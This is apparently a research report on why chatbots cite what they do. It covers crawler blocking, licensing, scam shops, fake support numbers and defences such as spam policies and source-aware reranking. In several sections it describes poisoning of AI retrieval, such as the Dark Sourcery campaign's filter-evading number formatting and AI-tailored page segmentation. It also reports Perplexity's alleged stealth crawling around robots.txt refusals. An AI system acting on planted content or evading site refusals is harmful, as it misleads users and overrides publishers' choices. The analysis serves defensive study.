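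An answer can repeat a page's claim without endorsing it, and Guerra and colleagues counted an answer as using a page even if it doubted the claim it reported. In the April 2025 audit, most of the chatbot answers that referred to Pravda sites debunked the claim in question. Chatbots probably challenged the planted pages less often, because most answers that cited or used those pages contained no warning and no fact-checker had written about them. To learn how many people such a page would mislead, researchers would have to show the answers to readers and test their beliefs before and after, as the UK AI Security Institute did for subjects with plenty of reliable coverage.

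## Whether blocking changes what chatbots cite

A line in robots.txt can make a chatbot's answer worse only if the crawler obeys it, the article doesn't reach the chatbot by another route, the chatbot uses other sources instead, and those sources are less accurate. Researchers have measured compliance and citations several times but have hardly begun to measure accuracy.

### Whether crawlers obey

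TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, counts how often bots take pages that a site's robots.txt disallows. Digiday reports that 30% of AI bots' scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 were of disallowed pages. For ChatGPT-User, the program that opens pages at a user's request, the share was 42%. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* cites TollBit data for Europe in the first half of 2026, when ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the sites that had listed them by name.

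TollBit counts every such visit as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to visits a user initiates, so part of the 42% reflects a disagreement about the rules. The figure is also weak evidence about citations, because OpenAI says a site's place in ChatGPT's search results depends on OAI-SearchBot, not ChatGPT-User. A publisher that disallows only ChatGPT-User may therefore keep its links in ChatGPT's answers and still get the visits it tried to block.

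The best-known dispute over compliance began in August 2025, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler. Cloudflare's staff bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all crawlers in robots.txt and set the servers to refuse both of Perplexity's declared crawlers. Corral, Singhal and colleagues report in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that Perplexity could still describe the sites' contents in detail. After a refusal, they saw requests from a program posing as Chrome on a Mac, at internet addresses that Perplexity doesn't list. They estimate that this program makes 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler.

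According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had counted traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that Perplexity uses for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If so, the estimate of millions of requests is far too high. But the reply doesn't explain how Perplexity knew what was on the test sites. Fast Company Middle East notes that Perplexity never denied bypassing robots.txt. Perplexity argued that if a site would show a page to a person, it should also show it to a program acting for that person.

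In the same test, ChatGPT-User read the robots.txt file and stopped, and Cloudflare saw no further attempts under other names. That result may be out of date, because OpenAI dropped its promise to comply on 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land. TollBit's 42% comes from a quarter that was mostly over by then, so either OpenAI's practice changed before its documentation did, or Cloudflare's few test sites weren't typical.

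Both Cloudflare and TollBit sell services to publishers who want to control crawlers, so they benefit from evidence that robots.txt fails. Search Engine Journal reports that, from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare itself blocks training crawlers and user-triggered fetchers by default on pages with advertising, for domains new to its network. It still lets search crawlers in, so this default shouldn't remove many pages from search indexes.

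### Blocks that cost links

Sites that block Perplexity's crawlers get fewer visitors from it. In *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) followed 7,736 news and media sites, of which 2,309 blocked at least one of Perplexity's search and fetching crawlers at some point. They compared the change in visits from Perplexity after a site's first block with the change at sites that hadn't blocked. Blocking cut these visits by 46% to 48%, and the two groups' trends had not been diverging beforehand.

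That average may understate the effect on sites that Perplexity used often, because it includes sites that had no visitors from Perplexity to lose. It also counts clicks, so it can't show whether Perplexity cited the sites less often or users clicked less. Fewer citations are much more likely, since blocking a crawler gives users no reason to change their habits.

Lin (2026), cited by Meng Liu of Washington University in St. Louis, found that news sites fell in traffic rankings after blocking OpenAI's search crawler but not after blocking its training crawler. This makes it even harder to explain why Zhao and Berman found early losses after blocks that often targeted training crawlers.

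### How blocked articles get in anyway

A blocked article can still reach a chatbot through a copy. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The test used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries, according to Search Engine Land. Several tools cited syndicated or copied versions of the articles, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news*. If a newspaper blocks a crawler but licenses its stories to a news portal that allows it, the chatbot may cite the portal instead.

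Results for blocked articles differed widely between tools. Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) reports that Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from National Geographic, which had reportedly blocked Perplexity's crawlers. ChatGPT fully identified three of the 70 articles whose publishers blocked it and partly identified four. Gemini fully identified none of 100 blocked articles and partly identified two.

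Blocking may therefore have kept most of these articles from ChatGPT and Gemini, though the tools also made many mistakes with articles they could reach. More worryingly, a missing source led to a false answer much more often than to a statement that the tool couldn't find it. ChatGPT gave wrong or partly wrong details for the other 63 articles. Gemini did so for 73 of its 100 and declined to answer only 25 times. However, few users ask a chatbot to identify an article from an excerpt. For an ordinary question about the same event, another newspaper's article might have been just as good a source.

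Articles can also reach chatbots through an ordinary search index. None of the publishers in the Tow Center's sample blocked Copilot, probably because it shares a crawler with Microsoft's search engine Bing. Google's AI Overviews draw on pages that Googlebot collects. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, examined results pages where a site ranked in Google's top ten and an AI Overview appeared. The Overviews cited sites that block Google-Extended on 40% of these pages, and sites that block no AI crawlers on 47%. Google-Extended doesn't apply to AI Overviews, so the seven-point gap probably reflects other differences between the sites.

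BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* found that about 70% of ChatGPT's roughly 5,600 citations of leading news sites went to sites that disallow OAI-SearchBot, and nearly the same share went to sites that disallow ChatGPT-User. Old copies are unlikely to explain this, because only 15% of the cited publications in the wider dataset dated from before ChatGPT's launch. BuzzStream suggests that chatbots may take titles and short extracts from search results without opening the page. If so, a user could click a link and find that the article doesn't support the answer.

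BuzzStream's data can't establish whether blocking AI crawlers prevents citations, though its post calls the idea a "myth". Most of the biggest news sites block AI crawlers, so the sites that block could lose many citations and still receive most of the citations that go to big news sites. The post also gives exactly the same citation count for sites that block GPTBot and sites that block Google-Extended, which may be an error. To measure the effect, BuzzStream would need to compare citations to the same sites before and after they started blocking.

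### The BBC in four AI products

How often chatbots cite a publisher that blocks AI crawlers varies widely by product. The BBC, Britain's most widely used news source, blocks these crawlers. In October and November 2025, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports that in this test Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in 52.5% of answers and Perplexity in 36%, while ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it.

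The most informative comparison is between Google's Gemini and AI Overviews. Press Gazette notes that, at the time, the BBC could block Gemini and stay in Google Search, but blocking AI Overviews meant leaving Search. The BBC appeared in about half of the AI Overviews and in none of Gemini's answers. The two products differ in other ways, and only 61 of the 100 queries produced an Overview. But the gap can't be due to differences in publishers' quality or popularity, because both results are for the BBC.

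Later data on ChatGPT show the same pattern. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC stories in February 2026. GPT-5 cited the BBC in 0.2% of its answers, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none and Grok 4 in 28.5%. The researchers suspect that Grok's operator is less strict about following publishers' restrictions.

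In IPPR's test, the outlets that filled the gap were mostly reputable. ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of its answers, and IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) lists Reuters and the Independent as ChatGPT's next most common news sources. But allowing crawlers was evidently not enough to get an outlet cited. GB News allowed every AI crawler that BuzzStream checked, yet it appeared in 3% of ChatGPT's answers. The Telegraph appeared in 4% and the Daily Mail in none, according to a copy of IPPR's announcement in Caithness Business' *Should the BBC allow greater access to its news content*.

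The BBC's absence therefore made ChatGPT's sources less varied but not obviously less reliable. The reduced variety is still a problem, because a mistake or a slanted choice of stories at the Guardian can affect more than half of the answers.

### What licensing deals change

The Guardian licenses its journalism to OpenAI. Digital Watch's *AI news needs 'nutrition labels', UK think tank says* reports that IPPR found that some AI tools rely heavily on outlets with such agreements. A deal could raise an outlet's share by giving the chatbot reliable access to its articles, or because the chatbot's developer favours its partners. But the Guardian was also Gemini's most cited publisher, with 37% of publisher citations compared with 27% on ChatGPT, so its deal with OpenAI can't be the whole explanation. Its large free website would also make it easy to cite without a deal.

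The Tow Center found that a licensing deal didn't guarantee that a chatbot would cite the publisher accurately. Click-through rates to websites also fell sharply in 2025 for sites with and without AI deals, according to TollBit figures reported by The Current.

To isolate the effect of a deal, researchers would have to track an outlet's citations before and after it signed and compare them with those of similar outlets that didn't sign. They could do the same for publishers that block crawlers and later let them back in.

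### One site that left Google's answers

Zyppy, a firm that advises websites on search rankings, used Google's new opt-out from 1 to 29 September 2026, which allows a small before-and-after comparison. Shortly before, AI Overviews had cited Zyppy on six of the ten results pages in Liu's data where it ranked in the top ten. During the opt-out, they cited it on none of seven. A refusal can therefore remove a site from the citations completely when the search company applies it to its own index.

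Hardly any other sites seem to have opted out. A week after Google opened the setting to everyone, AI Overviews were still citing more than 99.5% of the 14,871 AI-blocking sites that Liu could track closely. The share of uncited sites still hadn't risen by mid-November, so the opt-out doesn't seem to have skewed Google's answers yet.

The same data show why a before-and-after comparison of one publisher can mislead. Just before 31 August, on a fixed set of searches, AI Overviews cited Reddit on 51% of the pages where Reddit ranked in the top ten. The rate was 43% a week later and 52% in November. The rates for Quora and Medium, which don't block Google-Extended, fell at least as much, so Google had probably changed how it selects sources. Without those two sites for comparison, a researcher could easily have mistaken Reddit's drop for a partial opt-out through the new setting.

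### Where the visitors go instead

Zhou and colleagues also looked at which sites gain when others block Perplexity. Reliable outlets were again the most likely to block, and as they did so, the average reliability of the sites still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity fell.

The average reliability of the sites people visited through Perplexity fell only slightly, and it stayed above that of the sites people reached through ordinary search. Large, reliable outlets that remained open seem to have taken much of the traffic. In the study's statistical model, a rise of ten percentage points in traffic-weighted blocking among publishers of similar size was associated with about 52% more Perplexity visits to those that stayed open. The same rise among publishers of similar reliability was associated with 17% more visits.

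These percentages probably overstate the diversion. Perplexity was growing while the large publishers were blocking it, and its growth may have brought more visitors to large sites than to tiny ones. Large open sites would then have gained visitors even if no publisher had blocked Perplexity. The researchers checked their result by shuffling the sites' size and reliability ratings at random, which made the effect disappear. But shuffling would also remove any difference in growth between large and small sites, so the check can't rule out this explanation.

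### What happens when five of ten pages close

When reliable sites block a chatbot's crawler, other reliable sources can fill the gap only if enough of them remain. Suppose a chatbot reads three pages at random from ten relevant ones, of which eight are reliable and two are not. Of the 120 possible sets of three pages, eight include both unreliable pages, so there is about a 7% chance that most of what it reads is unreliable. If five of the reliable pages become blocked, three reliable and two unreliable pages remain. Three of the ten possible sets now include both unreliable pages, so the chance rises to 30%.

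The same five closures have a very different effect on subjects with more or less coverage.

| Reliable pages at first | Unreliable pages | Chance that most pages read are unreliable | Chance after five reliable pages close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 10% | 11% |
| 8 | 2 | 7% | 30% |
| 5 | 2 | 14% | 100% |

Real search systems rank pages instead of choosing them at random. A system that always ranked reliable pages first would still find three of them in the first two cases, so the closures would do no harm. In the last case, no ranking could help because no reliable page is left.

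Leakage reduces the effect. If open websites carry copies of two of the five closed articles in the middle row, the chatbot can choose from five reliable pages and two unreliable ones, and the chance falls from 30% to 14%. Leakage helps least where coverage is already thin, because other websites often republish national and international stories but rarely republish a local paper's council report or a hobbyist's water-filter test.

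### Whether answers become less accurate

The questions based on BBC stories come closest to testing accuracy. Each had five possible answers, and the models could search the web.

| Model | Answers that cited the BBC | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 28.5% | 95.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 69.0% |

Claude answered nine in ten questions based on BBC stories correctly without ever citing the BBC, so other sources must carry most of what the BBC reports. They may not replace it completely, though, because models could answer some questions without searching. With search switched off, they still got 51% to 61% right, partly by reasoning from the answer options. The researchers also removed the options from one day's questions, and accuracy across the six models fell from 87% to about 70%. The table can't show how the BBC's block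 affects the answers, because the models differ in much more than their access to the BBC.

In more than 70% of the mistakes, the model had found nothing relevant or had relied on a source with different details. For example, one BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources gave 10% to 12%, and models answered from the English ones. Cloudflare found that when it successfully blocked Perplexity, the chatbot also turned to other websites, and its answers became less specific.

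Accuracy was 79% for Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five languages. Models often failed to find sources for local incidents and obscure names, which fits the worked example, since fewer outlets cover them. But Suzgun and colleagues attribute the Hindi gap mainly to language and poor indexing, and they didn't test whether unblocking the BBC's pages would close it.

Nobody appears to have measured how chatbots' accuracy changes when a publisher blocks crawlers. To do so, researchers could recruit 40 local news publishers and have a random half refuse search crawlers and user-triggered fetchers at the server for two months. Each week, they would write questions about stories that only one publisher had covered and about stories with wider coverage. They would ask several chatbots each question many times and record false answers separately from refusals. Random assignment would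 protect the comparison from changes that affect all publishers, such as September's change in Google's results. If thin coverage makes blocking harmful, accuracy should fall for the exclusive stories and barely change for the others.

A cheaper version could use invented products like the Osperra. Researchers would publish a maker's page and a critical laboratory test for each product, then block crawlers from half of the tests. They could then see whether the chatbots repeated the maker's claims or said they had found no independent test.

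## Whether ordinary questions are affected by scams and paid promotion

Shopping questions are common, whereas Google complained that the propaganda questions in NPR's test were rare and unlike normal use. IAB's *When AI Guides the Shopping Journey* (2025), from the US advertising industry's trade body, reports that nearly 40% of US consumers use AI when shopping. EMARKETER's *Brands risk losing shoppers when AI questions product credibility* reports that about half of the people who shop with AI have decided against a product because an assistant raised concerns about it. A seller or scammer who can change those answers can make money from them.

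### Fake shops

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. It collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. The questions were ones a shopper might ask, such as which websites are best for buying a brand or whether it ships abroad. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026), citing The Verge, reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

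Overall, about 9% of the chatbots' answers included a risky site. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, explains that Podqi counted shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses. Podqi included answers that warned the shopper about the site, but these made up only 9% of the risky answers. Another 34% mentioned the site without a warning, and 57% recommended it. Chatbots therefore recommended a risky site in about one answer in twenty.

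Most of the warnings came from ChatGPT, which warned shoppers in 24% of its risky answers. If Podqi asked each chatbot the same number of questions, the other two warned shoppers in only a few percent of theirs.

Some of the risky sites were abandoned addresses rather than working scams. An abandoned address does no harm until someone buys it and opens a fake shop there. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) gives a figure of over 18% from Podqi's research, but that figure includes all "fraudulent or invalid" sites, a wider category than working scams.

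Questions about international delivery and regional shops produced the worst results, with risky sites in 16% of answers. Chatbots sometimes invented regional shops for brands that have none. Asking for a brand's regional websites presumes they exist, so it can be a leading question even though the shopper has no false story in mind. In one answer, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

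Podqi has a commercial interest in the problem, which gives it a reason to choose difficult questions and define risk broadly. Its figure also fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month. The AI companies may have fixed some answers, some of the sites may have closed, or the rounds may have used different mixes of questions. Google and OpenAI replied that they keep improving their protection against deceptive sites, and Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests.

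### Bank logins and cloned shops

Netcraft, a cybersecurity firm that also sells protection to brands, found a much lower rate with a stricter definition. For *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026), it asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to log in to large banks and retailers. The 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links. Netcraft counted only links to live pages that attackers controlled, and found them in 1.7% of the answers, or about 50. Perplexity again did worst. The first link in one Copilot answer led to a fake Wells Fargo login page built to steal passwords.

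In 2025, Netcraft found that 34% of the sites that AI assistants gave for a brand didn't belong to it. Those assistants had no web search, and they had made up many of the addresses, which were unregistered. That rate isn't comparable with the one in the new test, but the source of the danger has changed. A made-up address becomes dangerous only if a criminal registers it, whereas the pages in the new test were already online and the chatbots found them by searching.

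Criminals also clone real retailers' websites and take payment for goods that never arrive. Ask Silver, a free scam-checking service, found that chatbots were recommending these clones, and published the finding with National Trading Standards, a British consumer protection body, in *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*. Four of the five clones it lists imitate the shoe chain Russell & Bromley. Landymore notes that the clones copy defunct websites of well-known brands. Once the original has closed, a search for the shop may find only imitations.

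National Trading Standards blames criminals who insert malicious documents into training data. The research it cites shows that such attacks are possible, but contains no evidence that anyone used one to promote these shops. Live retrieval is a simpler explanation, because a clone only has to rank well in one search.

### Fake support numbers

Gizmodo points out that scammers have planted false customer service numbers in Google's results for years. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes how a campaign called Dark Sourcery adapted the trick to chatbots. The scammers post their own phone number alongside an airline's or bank's name on social networks and on government and university websites. They write the number with emojis and unusual characters, which gets it past spam filters but doesn't stop a language model from reading it. A traveller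 who asks a chatbot how to cancel a flight may then get that number. The call centre offers real help but charges far more than the official fee, so some customers may never realise they were cheated.

Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, the Israeli researchers who uncovered the campaign, found active attacks on 374 brands and thousands of new posts a day. Even after a website deletes a post, archived copies can still supply the false number. The count of targeted brands doesn't show how many of them chatbots gave out false numbers for, or how often.

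Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its programme that rewards reports of security flaws. OpenAI closed their report because the results were "not reproducible". Chatbots' answers vary between attempts, but a false number that appears in one answer out of twenty will still reach about one in twenty people who ask. The researchers could answer OpenAI's objection by asking each question many times and publishing how often the false number appears.

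Other groups have found the same kind of scam. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes an AI search summary that gave Apple Pay users a false support number, where the person who answered asked for their account details. Gizmodo reports that the security company Aurascape found scam phone numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

Many wrong phone numbers have nothing to do with scams. In *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive asked seven AI models 178 questions about brands' phone numbers and compared the answers with the brands' customer service pages. A number that didn't match could be out of date. The agency's figures are also hard to reconcile, since it reports 64% accuracy overall but 68% for the least accurate model.

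| Question | Tester | What counted as a bad answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to buy a brand | Podqi | Impostor shops, suspected counterfeits, abandoned addresses | 9% |
| How to log in to a bank or shop | Netcraft | Links to live malicious pages | 1.7% |
| How to phone a company | Seer Interactive | Numbers that differ from the company's service page | 36% |

These rates differ widely, mainly because the testers counted different things, so none of them can be used as a general rate of scams in chatbot answers.

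### The hot-dog champion and other reputations

In February 2026, a BBC technology journalist tested AI systems by publishing a page on his own website that falsely claimed he was the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs. Netcraft reports that this single page, written with realistic generative engine optimization (GEO) techniques, got several major search engines to repeat the claim. ChatGPT also told other users that he was a champion, according to Landymore.

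The journalist chose a subject with no competition, because nobody else had ranked reporters by how many hot dogs they can eat. His test is also a single success, so it doesn't show how often the trick would fail. The experiment with 56 invented claims is a better guide to that.

Chatbots can also repeat claims from planted pages over a company's own account of itself. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Ahrefs, which sells marketing software, invented a brand, gave it an official FAQ page, and published a fake investigation of it on the blogging site Medium. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all relied on the investigation and repeated its false details about the founder and location. The mistake was to treat an article on a site where anyone can publish as an outside check. Preferring an outside report to a company's own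 publicity is often sensible, since companies leave out bad news.

An honest page can also mislead when few others cover the same subject. Seer Interactive's *GEO Experiment* reports that AI answers highlighted the only bad review the agency had received in 24 years. The agency believes that chatbots look for both good and bad points about any company, and search further when they find little criticism. Seer is not a neutral judge of its own reviews, but if it is right about how chatbots search, a rival could damage a small firm with one invented complaint.

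Private citizens and local politicians have even less written about them. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026), published shortly before the November 2026 US elections, reported on a network of fake local news sites covering races in 14 states. Researchers concluded that the network's operators wanted chatbots to favour certain candidates. A candidate for a county office may have only a campaign page and a line in the local paper, so a few invented articles could make up most of what a search finds. As with the Pravda network, evidence of an attempt to influence chatbots doesn't show that the attempt worked.

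### Why even famous brands have gaps

These cases resemble data voids, most clearly for small brands. A family-run shop has one real website, and a scammer can copy its text and photographs onto four more. Podqi found that risky links appeared about twice as often for smaller brands as for well-known ones.

Yet wide coverage protected famous brands less than data voids alone would suggest. It seemed to keep Pravda sites out of chatbots' answers in the April 2025 audit, but Podqi still found risky links for famous brands. The phishing page Netcraft reported imitated one of the largest banks in the United States. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an earlier case where Perplexity recommended a fake Wells Fargo page, hosted free on Google Sites, and listed the real page below it.

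The likely reason is that even a widely covered company gets little coverage that helps with these questions. Thousands of newspaper articles mention Wells Fargo, but hardly any give the address of its login page or warn that a particular imitation is false. Only the bank and perhaps a few directories answer the question. Phone numbers have the same problem. Seer Interactive found that 59% of the sources behind chatbots' phone numbers were third-party sites, where numbers may be outdated or open to tampering.

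Flooding could make these gaps worse. The Dark Sourcery scammers publish the same phone numbers repeatedly, and Globes quotes Lasker's warning that people trust a number "corroborated by multiple sources". Those sources may all lead to one call centre. But the scammers' posts on government and university websites may matter more than how many copies they publish.

### The trade in AI answers

Ordinary companies also pay to change what chatbots say about them. Agencies rewrite the companies' pages, software firms track how often chatbots mention a brand, and lawyers advise on correcting errors. In *Google's AI overviews are 44% more likely to trash your brand*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calls the negative remarks in AI answers a wake-up call for companies, but arguably good for consumers.

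Much of this work is legitimate. *Citation frustration part III*, a guide from the law firm Reed Smith, advises companies to clean up old press releases, directory listings and pages for discontinued products, because chatbots may present them as current. Shops can also format their prices and product details so that AI systems can read them easily. The Next Web's *AI is choosing which online stores you see* covers a study by Recomaze, which sells this service. Recomaze's chief executive argues that chatbots recommend the stores whose information they can "read and trust".

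Promotion becomes deceptive when it hides who is behind a claim. The maker of the Osperra filter can honestly publish a laboratory result under its own name, or pay a blogger who discloses the payment. If the blogger keeps the payment secret, readers will take an advertisement for an independent opinion. The maker could go further and set up a "consumer guide" that ranks its own filter first, or cite a laboratory that doesn't exist. All of these pages might contain the same sentence about lead, but a shopper who knew who was behind each one would trust some much less.

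A chatbot can lead shoppers to mistake an advertisement for an independent finding, even when the seller disclosed the payment. A blog post may state at the top that the product's maker paid for it, but a one-sentence summary can easily leave that out.

It is hard to tell whether companies get what they pay for. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports that when the marketing agency Fractl asked AI models the same question twice, about half of the brands they suggested changed. A brand that appears in an answer the day after an agency rewrites the brand's website may therefore be there by chance. Still, getting cited on a subject with no competition can be very cheap, as the $14 purchase showed.

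Techniques designed for AI may also get past filters that stop older kinds of spam. Netcraft cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines blocked 99.78% of traditional search manipulation. Methods built for AI retrieval, such as dividing a page into segments, doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers. Dividing up a page isn't dishonest in itself, so its use alone doesn't show whether a page comes from a scammer or an ordinary marketer.

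### How often people get these answers

The only figure for real users comes from National Trading Standards, which says the cloned shops get hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. It doesn't explain how anyone measured this, whether the number applies to each site or all of them together, or how many visitors paid.

Surveys of fraud are too broad to show how many chatbot users are affected. GB News' *Millions tricked into calling fake customer service numbers, Virgin Media O2 reveals* reports that one in eight people in the UK have come across fake numbers online, but that figure includes numbers seen on ordinary websites and in search results. Individual cases confirm that real users are affected, but not how many. Tech Edition's *Google’s AI results show fake support numbers, raising scam concerns* (2025) describes the case of Alex Rivlin, a real estate firm owner who looked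 up a cruise line's number through Google's AI Overviews.

As a rough estimate, if Podqi's rates held for real shoppers, 1,000 questions like the ones it asked would produce about 50 answers that recommend a risky site. In a study of more than 450 recorded AI shopping sessions and a survey of 600 consumers, covered by Search Engine Journal, one shopper in three clicked straight through from the assistant to a retailer. At that rate, about 17 of the 50 shoppers who received those answers would go directly to a shop. Some would choose a genuine shop from the same answer, and others would notice something wrong before paying. Only the AI companies know how many people ask such questions, and they could check their records for links to sites later exposed as scams.

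Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell a remedy. The British consumer group Which? is an exception. It put 40 common questions about money, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools and found inaccurate and risky advice, but it didn't test whether someone had planted the errors. Chatbots can therefore give bad answers to everyday questions without scammers being involved, and a count of bad answers will overstate manipulation unless someone traces them to their sources.

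These tests also don't show that chatbot users are in more danger than other shoppers, because Podqi tested three chatbots and Netcraft tested four AI services without comparing them with a conventional search engine. Ordinary search can lead to fake shops too. In *AI makes it easier to code websites, including ones that scam consumers*, McCarty Carino (2026) describes searching Google for the hair-care brand Davines. The top sponsored link led to a shop that falsely claimed to be the brand's official North American store.

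## Which defences work and what they cost

Search companies have been fighting fake shops and copied pages for decades, and they now apply the same rules to AI answers. A planted page must get through a search system before a model can read it, so the earliest defences act there. Later ones change how the model weighs its sources, what the user sees, or what the web contains. These defences address different problems. A filter that removes copied pages can't fill the gap left by a missing laboratory test, and paying newspapers for access does nothing about a million propaganda pages.

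### What the spam rules now cover

On 15 May 2026, Google stated that its spam policies also apply to AI answers in Search. The change extended existing rules and added no new ones (PPC Land, *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, 2026). Google says a site that tries to manipulate AI answers may now rank lower or disappear from the results.

Google's rule against "scaled content abuse", which means publishing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, fits flooding best. *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced the rule and applied it to pages made by people or software. Its current examples include translating scraped material and creating several sites to hide the scale of an operation, which nearly describes the Pravda network. Separate rules forbid fake customer service numbers and sites that impersonate a business.

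Microsoft has rewritten its Bing guidelines in a similar way. Search Engine Journal reports that the rule on keyword stuffing now covers text designed to trigger citations or AI responses. Offenders risk demotion or removal from Bing, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)*. Removal could affect answers well beyond Copilot if Microsoft's service powers most of the major assistants, as the company advertises.

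There is some evidence that Google's AI answers resist one common trick, in which a company publishes a "best of" list and ranks itself first. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test of 100 queries about business software by Ray, a search consultant. When Google's AI answers cited such a list, they left its publisher out of the recommendation 83% of the time. We can't tell whether the lists helped their publishers, because we don't know how often Google would have recommended those companies anyway. Self-ranking lists are also an easy case, because the web address reveals who wrote them. Ray has a commercial interest, since consultancies like hers help sites that Google has penalised.

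Less obvious spam is harder to police. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) points to a Cornell Tech paper on why enforcement at the source is difficult. *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* (Montti, 2026) reports that AI-written spam is becoming harder to catch and that filters that judge a page's content may no longer be enough. *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* (Montti, 2026) reports that in October Google extended its guidelines to a new category of spam that users post on other people's sites. This matters for chatbots because the public can post on most of the sites that AI search services cite most often.

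### Ranking sites by quality

If a search system can't tell from a page's text whether the page is spam, it can judge the site instead. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes multiplying each page's relevance score by a reliability score for its source. Suppose the Osperra maker's page scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.4 for reliability, which gives 0.36. A magazine's laboratory test that scores 0.7 for relevance and 0.9 for reliability gets 0.63 and moves ahead of it.

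Suppose a hobbyist has tested the filter carefully and published the results on a new blog. The page is very relevant, at 0.8, but the blog has no reputation and gets the same 0.4 as the maker. Its final score is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so it ranks behind the advertisement. These scores are invented, but any system that relies on reputation will have this problem with new and small sites. New local newspapers are especially vulnerable, because propagandists have set up hundreds of sites that look like local newspapers.

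Search systems probably do something like this already. In the experiment with 56 invented claims, Gemini was far more likely to show pages from an established website than pages from new ones. All the pages were equally false, so this preference kept out many planted pages but also showed planters that they would do better on an established site. Google says it generally assumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its domain. A scammer who posts a phone number on a university's website benefits from that assumption.

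Google tries to close this route with its site reputation policy, under which it acts against outside material that a site hosts mainly to help that material rank higher. The policy exempts forums and comment sections, which fall under the rules on user-generated spam. In the European Economic Area, Google may rank the offending section separately from the rest of the site but doesn't penalise it.

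Ranking pages by quality helps only when there are better pages to move up. If the only page about the Osperra is its maker's, that page ranks first no matter how low its quality score is.

### Limits per site and sudden bursts

A search system could also limit how many pages one site contributes to an answer. With a limit of one page per registered domain, the many Pravda sites that share a domain could contribute only one page between them. The limit would be less effective against the GEO seller who charged $14 and spread 13 posts over five websites, since five posts could still get through. It would also discard useful pages when one local newspaper has written six articles about a story that nobody else covered.

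The same seller published all 13 posts within 28 minutes, so a rule that distrusts sudden bursts of similar pages might have caught them. But the rule could also distrust news agency stories, which spread in much the same way. A burst is more suspicious if it comes from new sites with no readers, though using that as a test again puts new publishers at a disadvantage. An attacker can avoid the rule by spreading the posts over a month.

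Nobody appears to have published a test of either rule on a live chatbot. Both are meant to counter claims repeated many times, so neither helps much where a single planted page is enough to change the chatbot's answer.

### Training a model to ask where its sources got their information

Some copies of a claim will get past any filter, and removing copies or retraining a model to resist repetition has only partly worked. A more ambitious approach is to reward a model for checking whether its sources are independent.

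Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had passed Tencent's check for correctness, but a third cited several pages that went back to the same original source. A test that graded only the final answers would have missed this problem.

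The researchers then devised a score from 1 to 7. The grader asks a series of questions about an answer and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant page?
2. Do at least two cited pages support it?
3. Do those pages go back to at least two independent sources?
4. Does the answer notice any conflict between the pages?
5. Does it describe the agreement or conflict accurately?
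6. If there is a conflict, does it weigh the two sides sensibly?

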